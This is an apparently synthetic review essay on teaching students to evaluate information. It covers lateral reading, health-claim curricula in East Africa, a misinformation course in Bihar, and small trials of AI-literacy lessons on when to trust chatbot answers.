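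Even with those doubts, the result compares well with most of the teacher training in earlier trials. China's national course took 15 days of each teacher's time and had no measurable effect. In this trial, teachers learned to give a short set of lessons on one skill, which researchers had identified by watching people who were good at it. The trial does not show how much of the result came from the training and how much from the lessons, but the training did give teachers lessons they could use in class.

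Colleges have tried the method too. *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course* (2021) describes a course that students took in their own time, with no live teaching, and lists earlier studies in which middle school, high school and college students improved after in-person lessons. An online version matters because some courses are very large. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* describes an American government course with more than 4,000 students a year, 15 instructors and 42 sections. Rewriting it would have been extremely difficult to coordinate, so Evans, a political scientist, turned to the free lessons that Wineburg's group had already written.

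Neither the district trial nor the online course shows what students do years later. Both took place in English in the United States, where a search on almost any lobbying group turns up a newspaper investigation or a long Wikipedia entry. A pupil who leaves a page to check it and searches in a language with fewer websites may find much less. Schools also have to decide who should teach the skill. McGrew and Breakstone (2023), in *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, argue for teaching it in more than one subject, which would give pupils more practice but require training many more teachers.

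### Two decades of the wrong lesson

In the Make It Mindful interview *Justin Reich (MIT) on "local science," AI hype cycles*, Reich calls the fact-checker study "a gut punch for an old teacher like me" and says schools taught the wrong methods for about 25 years. He counts from 1995, which he gives as the year Google was founded, but Google was founded in 1998. Dates from published work give a slightly shorter period.

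| Year | Step | Years since Kapoun's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Kapoun publishes five criteria for judging web pages | 0 |
| 2003 | Reich begins teaching pupils to search the web | 5 |
| 2017 | Wineburg and McGrew release their study as a working paper | 19 |
| 2019 | A peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 21 |
| 2021 | The district-wide trial appears | 23 |

The last step was the one school officials would have needed, because it showed that ordinary teachers could teach the better method to ordinary pupils. It came so long after Kapoun's article that a child who started school when the article was published could have finished college in the meantime.

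Reich also says in the interview that the old lessons made pupils worse at evaluating websites, which goes further than the evidence. Wineburg and McGrew did not teach anyone a checklist, so their study could not show whether pupils who had learned the CRAAP test were easier to fool than pupils who had learned nothing. They wrote only that relying on a checklist could make students more vulnerable. Their study does show that the features on the lists misled clever, well-educated people, and that the fact-checkers, who did best, treated those features with suspicion.

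Teachers could not easily have noticed that the method was failing. Reich says it was not obvious in his classroom, and as a second-year teacher he had no way to test it. Pupils filled in their checklists and gave reasons for their answers, so they looked as if they were learning to think critically.

Better teacher training would have made things worse. Suppose a district in 2005 had given every history teacher a coach who visited once a fortnight and helped them explain "authority" more clearly, draw quiet pupils into the discussion and return to the checklist often enough for it to stick. Observers would have rated the lessons more highly, but the pupils would still have trusted minimumwage.com, perhaps with more confidence than before. Effective training methods, such as rehearsal and feedback, spread an untested idea as efficiently as a tested one, and the habits they build are harder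 to undo.

The checklist has some merit. Reich says that it seemed reasonable and evidence-informed at the time, and that experts in library science had developed it. Most of its questions are the right ones. The fact-checkers also wanted to know who was behind a page and why they had made it, and several began by opening the "about" page, as a checklist would tell them to. The CRAAP test includes a question about whether other sources confirm the information. A librarian could fairly argue that the fault lay in how teachers used the list, and that a beginner needs some list to start from.

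Checklists mix the most useful question with a couple of dozen weaker ones, such as whether the page has spelling mistakes. Wineburg and McGrew found checklists of up to 30 questions, and doubted that anyone would spend fifteen minutes answering them for a single site. The fact-checkers used the "about" page to find a name to search for, and did not believe what it said. Checklists probably also worked better on the amateurish pages of the 1990s than on professionally designed sites. Some of their questions are still useful once a reader knows a source is sound and worth reading carefully.

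### An answer with no page to leave

Lateral reading works on websites partly because a pupil can learn a lot about a whole site from one search. Once she knows that a public relations firm runs minimumwage.com, she can treat everything on it with caution. The same search helps little with a chatbot, because the same company is behind its right and wrong answers, and the answers often name no author or source.

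Pupils can still check a claim against other sources. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, describe asking a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier had fired the first shot and that two or three British soldiers had died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there. Neither mistake would seem odd to most pupils. Wineburg and Ziv therefore object to the common advice to be wary of anything that "sounds fishy", because pupils are still learning the facts they would need to tell.

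Pupils have to check this answer's claims about the first shot and the casualties separately, since one can be right and the other wrong. They cannot do that for every sentence a chatbot writes, so they also have to choose which claims matter enough to check. Fact-checkers make a similar choice when they decide which search results to ignore, but Wineburg's lessons grew out of judging sources, which is a somewhat different skill from choosing claims.

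Wineburg and Ziv thought schools were already repeating with AI the mistake they had made with the web. Guidance from several states warned that AI could be biased or inaccurate and told pupils to evaluate its answers critically, without teaching them how. Wineburg and Ziv compared this to telling learner drivers to be careful without mentioning blind spots. They recommended explaining why nobody can judge an answer by its tone, and then teaching pupils to search, starting by comparing the chatbot's answer with the Wikipedia entry.

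They also mention, with approval, a study in which people who saw AI do poorly at recognising Black and brown faces became more sceptical of its other answers. Such a demonstration, like lessons that show only AI's mistakes, could lead people to rely on AI too little, and that risk grows as chatbots improve. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots handled foreign false claims surprisingly well. The experts they consulted still advised readers to check the underlying sources, however they began their research.

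Wineburg's group, now called the Digital Inquiry Group, has started to adapt its method for chatbots. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) report a pilot in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student approved because it "touches on everything you could think of to ask". Some of the Stanford students had similarly preferred the bullying article because it gave them more information. The group is trying out lessons in which students ask a chatbot for its sources and steer it away from Reddit threads and random blogs towards people who know the subject.

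When pupils ask a chatbot for its sources, they have pages to look up, so lateral reading applies much as before. But chatbots sometimes invent references, and a real page may not support the claim beside it. A pupil who sees a row of links and reads no further makes the same mistake as the historians who were reassured by the references. Lessons would need to teach pupils to open the link, find the relevant sentence and check who published the page.

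A chatbot can also help with checking. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist whose work Wineburg and McGrew drew on, has shown that asking a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim produces better answers than asking whether it is true. In *Teaching Critical Reasoning with AI*, he uses a chatbot to survey a dispute about the Wright brothers before students move to ordinary search for the details, where he finds chatbots weaker. This suits students who already know how to search, but others may stop at the survey.

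Lateral reading also depends on other websites being reliable. Ziv and Wineburg, in *How to save Wikipedia from AI*, warn that AI companies are using Wikipedia's material while drawing away its readers. Chatbots learn from Wikipedia, and if AI writes more of the pages that pupils turn to, two sources that agree may both be repeating the same mistake. Pupils would then need to ask where each source got its information, as historians do with old documents.

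### Wineburg's doubts about AI literacy

In a January 2026 episode of TeachLab, a podcast Reich hosts, Wineburg doubted that anyone yet knows what "AI literacy" means and warned that hastily written guidelines could repeat old mistakes (*AI Literacy Part 1 "Where Angels Fear to Tread" with Sam Wineburg*). By then California and several other states had passed laws requiring schools to teach AI literacy, and Google alone had committed more than $40 million to training teachers and students.

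Reich similarly thinks current AI literacy frameworks have about as much evidence behind them as the CRAAP test had when it was new, and he expects good evidence to take a decade or more. Until then, he wants schools to tell pupils that what they are learning about AI is a best guess, and to compare pupils' work from before and after they began using AI.

The obvious reply is that pupils are using chatbots now. The next episode of Reich's TeachLab, *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI Literacy* (2026), features Maureen Russo Rodriguez, a language teacher in Massachusetts who co-founded a network of more than 900 educators from over 300 schools. She argues that teachers should learn how AI works and start experimenting with it.

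The history of web literacy suggests that schools do not have to treat all of AI literacy as equally uncertain. Trials support teaching pupils to search well and to check a claim against an independent source, at least for websites. The Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims* already has pupils apply these skills to a chatbot's answers, though the new lessons on AI answers still need a trial of their own. There is a weaker case for spending class time on methods of writing prompts or lists of signs that an answer is wrong. The first worry raised by the Digital Inquiry Group may prove the most basic. Wineburg has said there is "no indication" that students have the skills they would need to check a chatbot's response.

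Reich's before-and-after comparison could miss the kind of failure he describes, because pupils' essays might look better in the year they began using chatbots even if the pupils had stopped noticing errors. A teacher could learn more by testing the class on a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers before and after the lessons. Reich could have run a similar test in a single class period in 2004, with one good website and one polished fake. It might have shown him that the checklist was not working, though it would not have shown him what to teach.

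## School programmes that taught pupils to judge claims

Researchers in Uganda decided what pupils should learn, and how to test it, before schools used their lessons. Their project, Informed Health Choices, teaches people to judge claims about treatments, meaning anything people do to stay well or get better. If a child hears that a herb cured a neighbour's malaria, the lessons should help her ask whether one recovery is a good reason to believe the claim. Ordinary teachers taught the lessons after two or three days of training, and a year later their pupils were still well ahead of other pupils. A course in the Indian state of Bihar, taught by specially recruited teachers, also had effects that lasted for months.

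### Nine lessons and a comic book

The researchers began with a list of concepts people need to judge treatments, and Ugandan teachers helped them choose 12 that suited primary schools. One is that personal stories are a weak basis for believing a treatment works. Another is that a fair comparison needs similar groups of people. The team then wrote lessons, tried them out and developed a test.

*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial in 120 primary schools in central Uganda. Half the schools, chosen at random, taught lessons on judging claims to their fifth-year pupils, most of them aged 10 to 12. The teachers attended a two-day workshop that went through every lesson. Each child received an exercise book, and the textbook was a comic about two children who learn to question what they hear. The teachers'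 guide supplied lesson plans, extra examples and answers with explanations. Classes spent 80 minutes a week on the lessons for nine weeks, 12 hours in all.

The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept, and the pass mark was 13. Guessing would get about nine right. At the end of term, 69.0% of children in the schools with lessons passed, against 26.8% in the other schools. A year later, the figures were 80.1% and 51.5%. Both groups had improved, but the comparison group had improved more. The researchers considered several explanations for this, including practice from taking the test once and growing older, and found none convincing.

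In schools with lessons, 62% of enrolled pupils took the second test, compared with 45% in the other schools. Even under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions about the children who missed the test, pupils who had the lessons scored 6.4 percentage points higher on average. The lessons also helped weak readers, though less than strong ones. Among children without basic reading skills, 59% of those who had the lessons passed after a year, compared with 37% of those who did not.

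Teachers and observers reported no adverse events. Marks in English, maths, science and social studies were about the same in both groups, although not every school supplied them. Schools had fitted the extra 12 hours into library periods, evenings and weekends.

### Older pupils in three countries

The project then moved to secondary schools. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 pupils aged nearly 16 on average. The secondary school lessons were cheaper to provide. Teachers opened them on a phone or computer and taught with a projector or a blackboard, and pupils got no books. Ten 40-minute lessons covered nine concepts in about seven hours.

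One teacher from each school attended a two- or three-day workshop. The workshop leaders had tested the lessons or belonged to the teacher networks that helped develop them. The trainers in the larger IPEELL trial had no such experience.

The teachers needed the lessons too. At the end of term, 66% of teachers in the comparison schools passed the pupils' test, and 10% reached the higher score that the researchers counted as mastery. Among teachers who had given the lessons, 97% passed and 84% reached mastery. These teachers may have learned as much from teaching the material as from the workshop.

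At the end of term, 58.1% of pupils who had the lessons passed the test, against 25.7% of the others. A year later the figures were 52.6% and 28.7%, though 27% of pupils were missing from the second test. Nearly half the pupils who had the lessons did not pass the second test, and the researchers concluded that these pupils needed more teaching or a different kind.

Chesire and colleagues also asked about harms, which few education trials do. About 18% of pupils found the lessons stressful, and 26% reported some other bad effect or disadvantage. More than three-quarters had challenged a teacher because of what they learned, though only 10% of teachers minded. Half the teachers had seen pupils rely on the false claims the lessons used as examples. The researchers asked only in schools that taught the lessons, so they could not tell how much of this the lessons caused. Still, a lesson that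 shows pupils a chatbot's invented cause of a riot could leave some of them remembering the false cause.

### A government course in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a course with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state, where few teenagers had their own phone in 2023. Villages assigned at random to the course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The sessions covered what misinformation is, how bias affects judgement, how to check a source, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims.

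A state government agency officially offered the course, which came with a certificate and was held after school in community libraries. The researchers did not use the pupils' own teachers because officials had told them that public school staff were overburdened and often absent. Their partner organisation picked 50 instructors from 400 applicants through interviews and two days of training. The instructors included school teachers, journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and all worked from the same detailed lesson plans.

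The other villages got four classes in conversational English, so extra attention alone can't explain the results. But the English teachers came from a separate pool, and differences between the teachers may account for part of the effect.

In the weeks after the last session, pupils rated eight news stories, four true and four false, including one claiming that cow urine cures COVID-19. Those offered the course were better at telling true from false by 0.32 SD, and the result held without the two stories that had come up in class. That figure is an average over everyone offered the course, and only about half the pupils attended all four sessions, so the effect on those who attended was larger.

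Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and found an advantage of 0.26 SD. Pupils who had taken the course were also better, by 0.31 SD, at judging political stories that had spread during the 2024 election, although the course had deliberately avoided politics. The researchers questioned one parent or guardian of each pupil, and those whose children had been offered the course judged health stories better by 0.27 SD. Pupils had taken homework and summary sheets home, which may be how the lessons reached their parents.

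Pupils did no better on questions about the definitions of media bias and confirmation bias, although the course had taught both. A quiz on terms would therefore have missed their gains in using what they had learned. The course also had no overall effect on whether pupils chose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine or volunteered to correct rumours. Boys became more willing to act, but girls did not, which the researchers attribute to local expectations of girls.

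The course cost about $4.84 per pupil. The researchers estimate that it could cost under $1 if existing teachers taught it and start-up expenses were excluded, but they did not test the course with existing teachers.

### The average effect and what the tests measure

The meta-analysis *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pools the results of 49 experiments with 81,155 people and finds an average improvement of 0.60 standard deviations (SD). The effect was 0.27 SD for reducing belief in false stories, 0.76 SD for telling true stories from false ones, and 1.04 SD for reducing the sharing of false stories. Programmes with several sessions did better than those with one.

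These numbers are far above Kraft's benchmark of 0.20 SD for a large effect, but much of the research behind such averages is on very brief teaching. Amar and colleagues list six well-known media literacy experiments, in which people read a tweet, watched a three-minute video or, at most, had an hour's training. Researchers often test people in the same sitting, when they remember the advice and know what the experimenter hopes to see. Bihar's 0.32 SD is below the average for telling true from false, but it is more impressive because pupils took the test weeks later, mostly on stories they had not discussed. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, a review of the field, note that some media literacy programmes do not have the effect their designers intended.

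The Ugandan primary result is larger still. At the end of term, children who had the lessons scored 62.4% on average and the comparison children 43.1%. The SD was about 17 points, so the effect was roughly 1.1 SD. Nsangi and colleagues acknowledge that tests written by researchers tend to show larger effects, and they advise caution in comparing their result with those of other programmes. Their test had two questions on each concept taught in the lessons, and the comparison children had not been taught any of these concepts. Gains were smaller on tasks that were less like the lessons, as the one-year results below show.

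| Task, one year after the lessons | Had lessons | No lessons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: pass the test on the concepts taught | 80.1% | 51.5% | Nsangi and colleagues |
| Primary: answer both questions on a concept not taught | 36.4% | 27.3% | Nsangi and colleagues |
| Primary: report having thought about the basis of the last claim they heard | 53.7% | 48.8% | Nsangi and colleagues |
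| Secondary: pass the test on the concepts taught | 52.6% | 28.7% | Chesire and colleagues |
| Secondary: identify and correctly judge a claim met in the past week | 23% | 12% | Chesire and colleagues |

In the secondary trials, the lessons made no clear difference to the reasons pupils gave for taking or avoiding a treatment.

A test question presents a claim, signals that it needs judging and often hints at the relevant concept. Outside school, pupils have to notice the claim themselves and decide that it deserves some thought, perhaps while a parent is offering them a medicine. Even a pupil who judges the claim well may have no clinic nearby or no say in the decision. Each of these obstacles reduces the share of pupils for whom the lesson makes a difference.

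In Bihar the effect was no smaller for political stories than for health stories, but in both cases the task was the same, with an interviewer describing a story and asking whether it was accurate. Changing the subject seems to weaken the effect less than changing the situation. A pupil who can spot a false answer on a worksheet about chatbots may therefore also spot one in a history test, but may not think to check a chatbot's answers while using it to finish homework.

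### How the gains fade

The steepest fall came in a trial with parents of Ugandan primary pupils. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*) randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast teaching nine of the project's concepts or ordinary public health announcements. Research assistants brought the episodes to homes and workplaces each week for seven to ten weeks, so the parents did listen. The table gives pass rates with and without teaching in all the Informed Health Choices trials. The trials used different pass marks, so only the changes over time are comparable.

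| Programme | End of teaching: with, without | One year later: with, without | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary lessons, 12 hours, with exercise books | 69.0%, 26.8% | 80.1%, 51.5% | 42.2, then 28.6 |
| Secondary lessons, 7 hours, no books | 58.1%, 25.7% | 52.6%, 28.7% | 32.4, then 23.9 |
| Podcast for parents | 70.5%, 37.7% | 47.2%, 39.5% | 32.8, then 7.7 |

The researchers also report "retention", which compares the people who were taught with their own earlier results and leaves out the comparison group. In the secondary trials about 10.8% of pupils would have passed by guessing, so retention is (52.6 − 10.8) ÷ (58.1 − 10.8), or 88%. The parents' retention was 67%, although they had lost about three-quarters of their lead over parents who never heard the podcast.

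Semakula and colleagues think the parents forgot more than the children because the parents only listened, while the children read aloud, discussed examples and did exercises every week. Chesire and colleagues similarly suggest that the primary pupils retained more than the secondary pupils because the secondary pupils had less time and no exercise books. They cite research showing that people remember material better after answering questions on it than after studying it again. The explanation is plausible, but no trial randomly assigned people to more or less practice, and the groups also differed in age and hours of teaching.

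Very short lessons may have no lasting effect. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) tested three kinds of short lesson on disinformation with 459 Swedish upper secondary pupils, including a game about propaganda and manipulation on social media. None had a long-term effect on pupils' ability to tell credible news from misleading news. In India, Badrinathan tested an hour of face-to-face training with 1,224 people during the 2019 elections and found no effect, as reported in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*. She was later one of the researchers behind the Bihar course, which was six times as long and reviewed earlier material in each session.

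Nsangi and colleagues do not expect a single course to have large long-term effects on people's decisions, even though theirs lasted a year. They would return to the same concepts in later school years and add harder ones. Lessons about chatbots would need revisiting even if pupils forgot nothing, because chatbots keep changing.

### When pupils start to doubt everything

Suppose a pupil judges ten true stories and ten false ones. Before a course she believes nine of the true and six of the false, and afterwards she believes six of the true and three of the false. She would seem much improved on a test made up only of false stories, but she has only become more doubtful, and she makes seven mistakes across all twenty stories both before and after. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, which is how well a person tells true from false, separately from response bias, which is how inclined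 the person is to believe or doubt everything.

Some teaching does make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In an experiment in Pakistan, described in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), one group tended to label both fake and true news as fake. The paper also notes that in earlier studies, general warnings about misleading posts lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. In Bihar, pupils who took the course also became slightly more sceptical of true stories. Four months later that difference was no longer detectable, but the extra doubt about false stories remained.

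Other evidence suggests that people can be taught to judge news without becoming more doubtful in general. Psychological inoculation shows people the tricks of manipulative content before they meet it, usually through a game or a short video. A re-analysis of eight studies had raised doubts about this method. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) then examined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without this side effect. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier analysis. The larger analysis is the stronger evidence, but it covers games and videos, not school courses.

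*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports a similar result for AI-made pictures. Short lessons on particular visual flaws helped people spot fakes without making them doubt real photographs. The researchers attribute this to choosing flaws that distinguished fakes from photographs. But a checklist of visible flaws will mislead people once image generators stop making those mistakes.

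Whether extra doubt does harm depends on how trusting people already are. Bihar's pupils had trusted almost everything, true or false, and the researchers think a little more suspicion was acceptable in a country where large news outlets broadcast false stories. People elsewhere may already be suspicious enough. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people were on average better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

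General doubt would do more harm with a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose the pupil in the example asks a chatbot 100 questions and it answers 90 correctly. If the share of correct answers she believed fell from 90% to 60%, and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 30%, she would catch three more errors but reject 27 more correct answers.

Informed Health Choices may also have made pupils warier of well-founded claims, since six of its nine secondary school concepts begin with "Do not assume". Its pass rates do not show whether this happened.

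### What the successful programmes share

The East African and Indian courses were narrow. Pupils learned 9 or 12 concepts over a term, or spent four sessions on related ideas, rather than studying health or the media broadly. Teachers received finished lessons with examples and training in how to use them. In the main tests, pupils judged claims. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) supports this choice, finding that media literacy tests were better than people's ratings of their own skill at predicting how well they judged news.

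The trials of lateral reading also used a few ready-made lessons on one skill. But failed programmes may share these features, an objection Fletcher-Wood and Sims raised to similar lists of features for teacher training. Length and repetition may matter as much. In Bihar, pupils who attended only one session seemed to gain nothing, and most effects appeared after three. The researchers caution that keen pupils attend more, which makes the comparison less reliable.

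Nobody has yet established which parts of these programmes produced the results. Badrinathan told Schoenberger, who wrote about the Bihar study, that the next step is a trial in Brazilian public schools comparing two ways of teaching media literacy. The same team designed the Informed Health Choices lessons, wrote the tests and ran the trials, although two outside researchers assessed the risk of bias. The training was modest only because the team had already spent so much time choosing concepts, trying out drafts and checking the questions. A school district that ran a two-day workshop on AI without that preparation would be copying the part that took the least work.

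### Whether two days of training is enough

In the Informed Health Choices trials, ordinary teachers had two or three days of training and no coach, yet their pupils gained far more than pupils of coached teachers usually do. This seems to conflict with the evidence that coaching changes teaching where courses alone often do not, but the comparison is uneven. A reading coach tries to improve what a teacher does every day, in a subject that the comparison pupils are also studying. The East African teachers only had to deliver nine or ten new lessons, in schools where nobody else was teaching the material and any competent lesson would put pupils ahead.

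The Bihar course provides little evidence of how well ordinary teachers would do, because the organisers chose the best applicants to teach it, sent monitors to check that they turned up, and gave them few classes. Amar and colleagues caution against assuming that the course would work as well in ordinary public schools.

Coaching might also have helped teachers in East Africa with both group work and timing. The secondary lessons offered small-group discussion, but teachers often kept to whole-class discussion, which they found more familiar and easier to manage. Many lessons planned for 40 minutes overran, some taking as long as two hours. Coaches' visits doubled the gain in the South African reading trial. A trial that added coaches to the Informed Health Choices lessons would test whether coaching also helps pupils learn to judge claims.

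Short teacher training is probably enough for the parts of critical use that can be scripted, such as checking a chatbot's claim about a battle in another source. It would also reach many schools quickly, since the secondary programme needed only one teacher from each. Deciding when not to use AI is harder to script, and teachers leading discussions about it may need someone to watch and advise them.

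Pupils, teachers and officials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda all said that the secondary programme's absence from the national curriculum and exams was an obstacle to spreading it. Teachers who found the lessons stressful most often blamed the lack of time to finish them and the time they took from other subjects.

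## Experiments in teaching pupils to question AI answers

The courses in East Africa and Bihar had thousands of pupils, comparison groups and tests months after the last lesson. Trials of lessons about AI answers are newer and much smaller. In Estonia, pupils who read a short text about ChatGPT rejected more of its right answers and did not clearly catch more of its wrong ones. In France, a two-hour workshop changed how pupils questioned a chatbot two days later. Chatbots are now so accurate that pupils who doubt them more can end up with fewer right answers.

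### Explaining how a chatbot works

In October 2024, 36 Estonian pupils in their final school year solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was right about four and wrong about the other four. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had first randomly assigned each pupil to read one of two texts. Nineteen pupils spent about four minutes on a text that explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips on using it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took them less than a minute.

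The puzzles came from a competition for younger pupils, so the pupils could do the maths. For each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and decided whether to use it. If they rejected it, they chose from four other answers. The wrong advice looked sound at first but contained mistakes that a careful reader could find. In one case, ChatGPT calculated that an object on a set of scales weighed minus 200 grams and continued without correcting the error.

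| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice, all eight puzzles | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The gap in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the gap in under-reliance probably is not. Overall, the pupils who had learned more about ChatGPT made slightly worse decisions about when to rely on it.

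The trial was small, and its sample was not typical. Ten of the 72 schools Puppart and Aru invited took part, and the pupils were volunteers. They also dropped five pupils who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which removed the least attentive readers from only one group. Pupils could not question ChatGPT or look anything up, so the trial tested whether they could spot a mistake by reading, which is only one part of critical use.

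Puppart and Aru offer two explanations for the continued over-reliance. Pupils who read the longer text did not report knowing more about ChatGPT's limits, perhaps because they already knew them. Alternatively, knowledge about AI may not change the habit of taking a quick answer. Pupils who spent longer on a piece of advice were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong, so slower thinking may have been linked to rejecting advice in general rather than to judging it better.

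Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which adults consulted a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. They answered 9% correctly, or 16% when researchers paid them for accuracy, compared with 27% for people without AI.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students, though such earlier experiments generally used a simulated AI. Results for warnings are less promising. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, an advance warning lowered people's general trust in information from AI, while a disclaimer did not. According to *Hallucinations in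 Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), that warning did not weaken the influence of the specific false claims people then read. The same paper lists a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

A brief explanation may work better when it covers which questions to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults without university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it riskier questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, against 3.12 for people who saw neither. Their intention to ask low-risk questions did not change. Unlike the Estonian text, the lesson therefore made people more careful where care was needed.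 But the study measured only intentions, and people with a worrying symptom may act differently.

### Practising with a chatbot

French pupils aged 13 to 15 got much more practice in a two-hour workshop run by Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*). The workshop began with how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups on prompts, the instructions a user types. For each task, they predicted whether a given prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

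Two days later, pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts were good, and three left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were weak, and the workshop had not used science problems.

| Measure | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
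| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The workshop pupils seemed to become more selective. They rejected noticeably more weak prompts than the untrained pupils but only slightly more good ones, and the second difference could be due to chance. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Untrained pupils lost about four points out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt, while trained pupils could rewrite one without losing marks. However, the two groups did not differ clearly on a combined measure of how well they told weak prompts from good ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on doubts they already had.

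Scores rose by about 0.3 SD, which is large for an education trial, but this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. All the pupils came from one school, and the timetable, rather than random assignment, decided which classes had the workshop. The analysis grouped answers by pupil but not by class, so one lively class or one good science teacher could account for part of the difference. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker pupils, their absence raised the workshop group's average score.

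The test also covered only part of critical use. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that they left out checking facts against other sources and deciding when not to use AI. A pupil could do very well by noticing that a prompt lacked a number and still believe a false cause of the 1919 riot, because a good prompt can get a false answer.

Before the science problems, pupils answered questionnaires about their attitude to AI and how they manage their own thinking. Neither questionnaire predicted their scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04) or how they handled the chatbot. The workshop changed pupils' behaviour but hardly changed their answers to the AI questionnaire, so a school that relied on a survey would have missed the effect.

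In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), secondary pupils in 11 classrooms wrote prompts and got instant feedback from an AI grader. They learned to include more background in their prompts, and in the first six classrooms their confidence in using AI to learn rose by about 10%. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether pupils could recognise a wrong answer, so their confidence may have risen without any improvement in judgement, which would be a poor result.

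In Greece, 109 pupils aged 16 spent about eight hours using ChatGPT-5, including tasks meant to provoke false answers, which the class then discussed. The study, *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), also had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires and interviews. Many of the 36 pupils interviewed said they now used AI only for subjects they already knew well enough to check. This rule is sensible for homework answers that nobody will look up, but it also rules out asking a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects, where it could help most. Pupils who could check a claim elsewhere would not need such a strict rule.

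### Longer courses and what they tested

A trial in the Chinese city of Chongqing spread its teaching over four weeks. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, describes it in a public registry of trials. The 480 students, in 24 classes at three vocational colleges, were all taking a course on career decisions. Six teachers each taught four classes, and a computer assigned one of each teacher's classes to each of four conditions:

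- a chatbot and a set of steps for making decisions
- the chatbot alone
- the steps alone
- neither

The steps were to define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, weigh the criteria, and then act and reconsider. Students had four weekly 45-minute sessions. They got full prompts for every step in the first session and less help each week, until only a final cue remained. Teachers often withdraw support gradually so that pupils learn to manage without it.

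Students took the judgement test after the steps had been removed. Both chatbot groups saw the same ten pieces of saved AI advice. Some advice was correct, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, clashed with the person's values or rested on too little information. Students got credit only if they responded suitably to the advice, reached a sound final judgement and explained it adequately. A student who rejected everything would therefore have failed the items with correct advice, and a lucky guess would not have earned credit.

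This design is stronger than the French one, and comparing the two chatbot groups would show what the steps added, since both had the same AI and the same teaching time. But Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, after it had finished, so outsiders cannot check the analysis against a plan published beforehand. More students missed the judgement test in the group with the chatbot alone, where 103 of 120 took it, than in the group that also had the steps, where 114 of 120 did. Each condition had only six classes, and the registry entry gives no results.

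The largest of these trials tested the effects of ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning, not students' judgement of AI. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran it with researchers at Bocconi University in Italy and reported it in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). More than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop. The researchers randomly assigned them, by class period, to get ChatGPT, an exercise in causal reasoning, both or neither. The exercise taught students to explain why a proposal would work and when it might fail, and did not cover AI.

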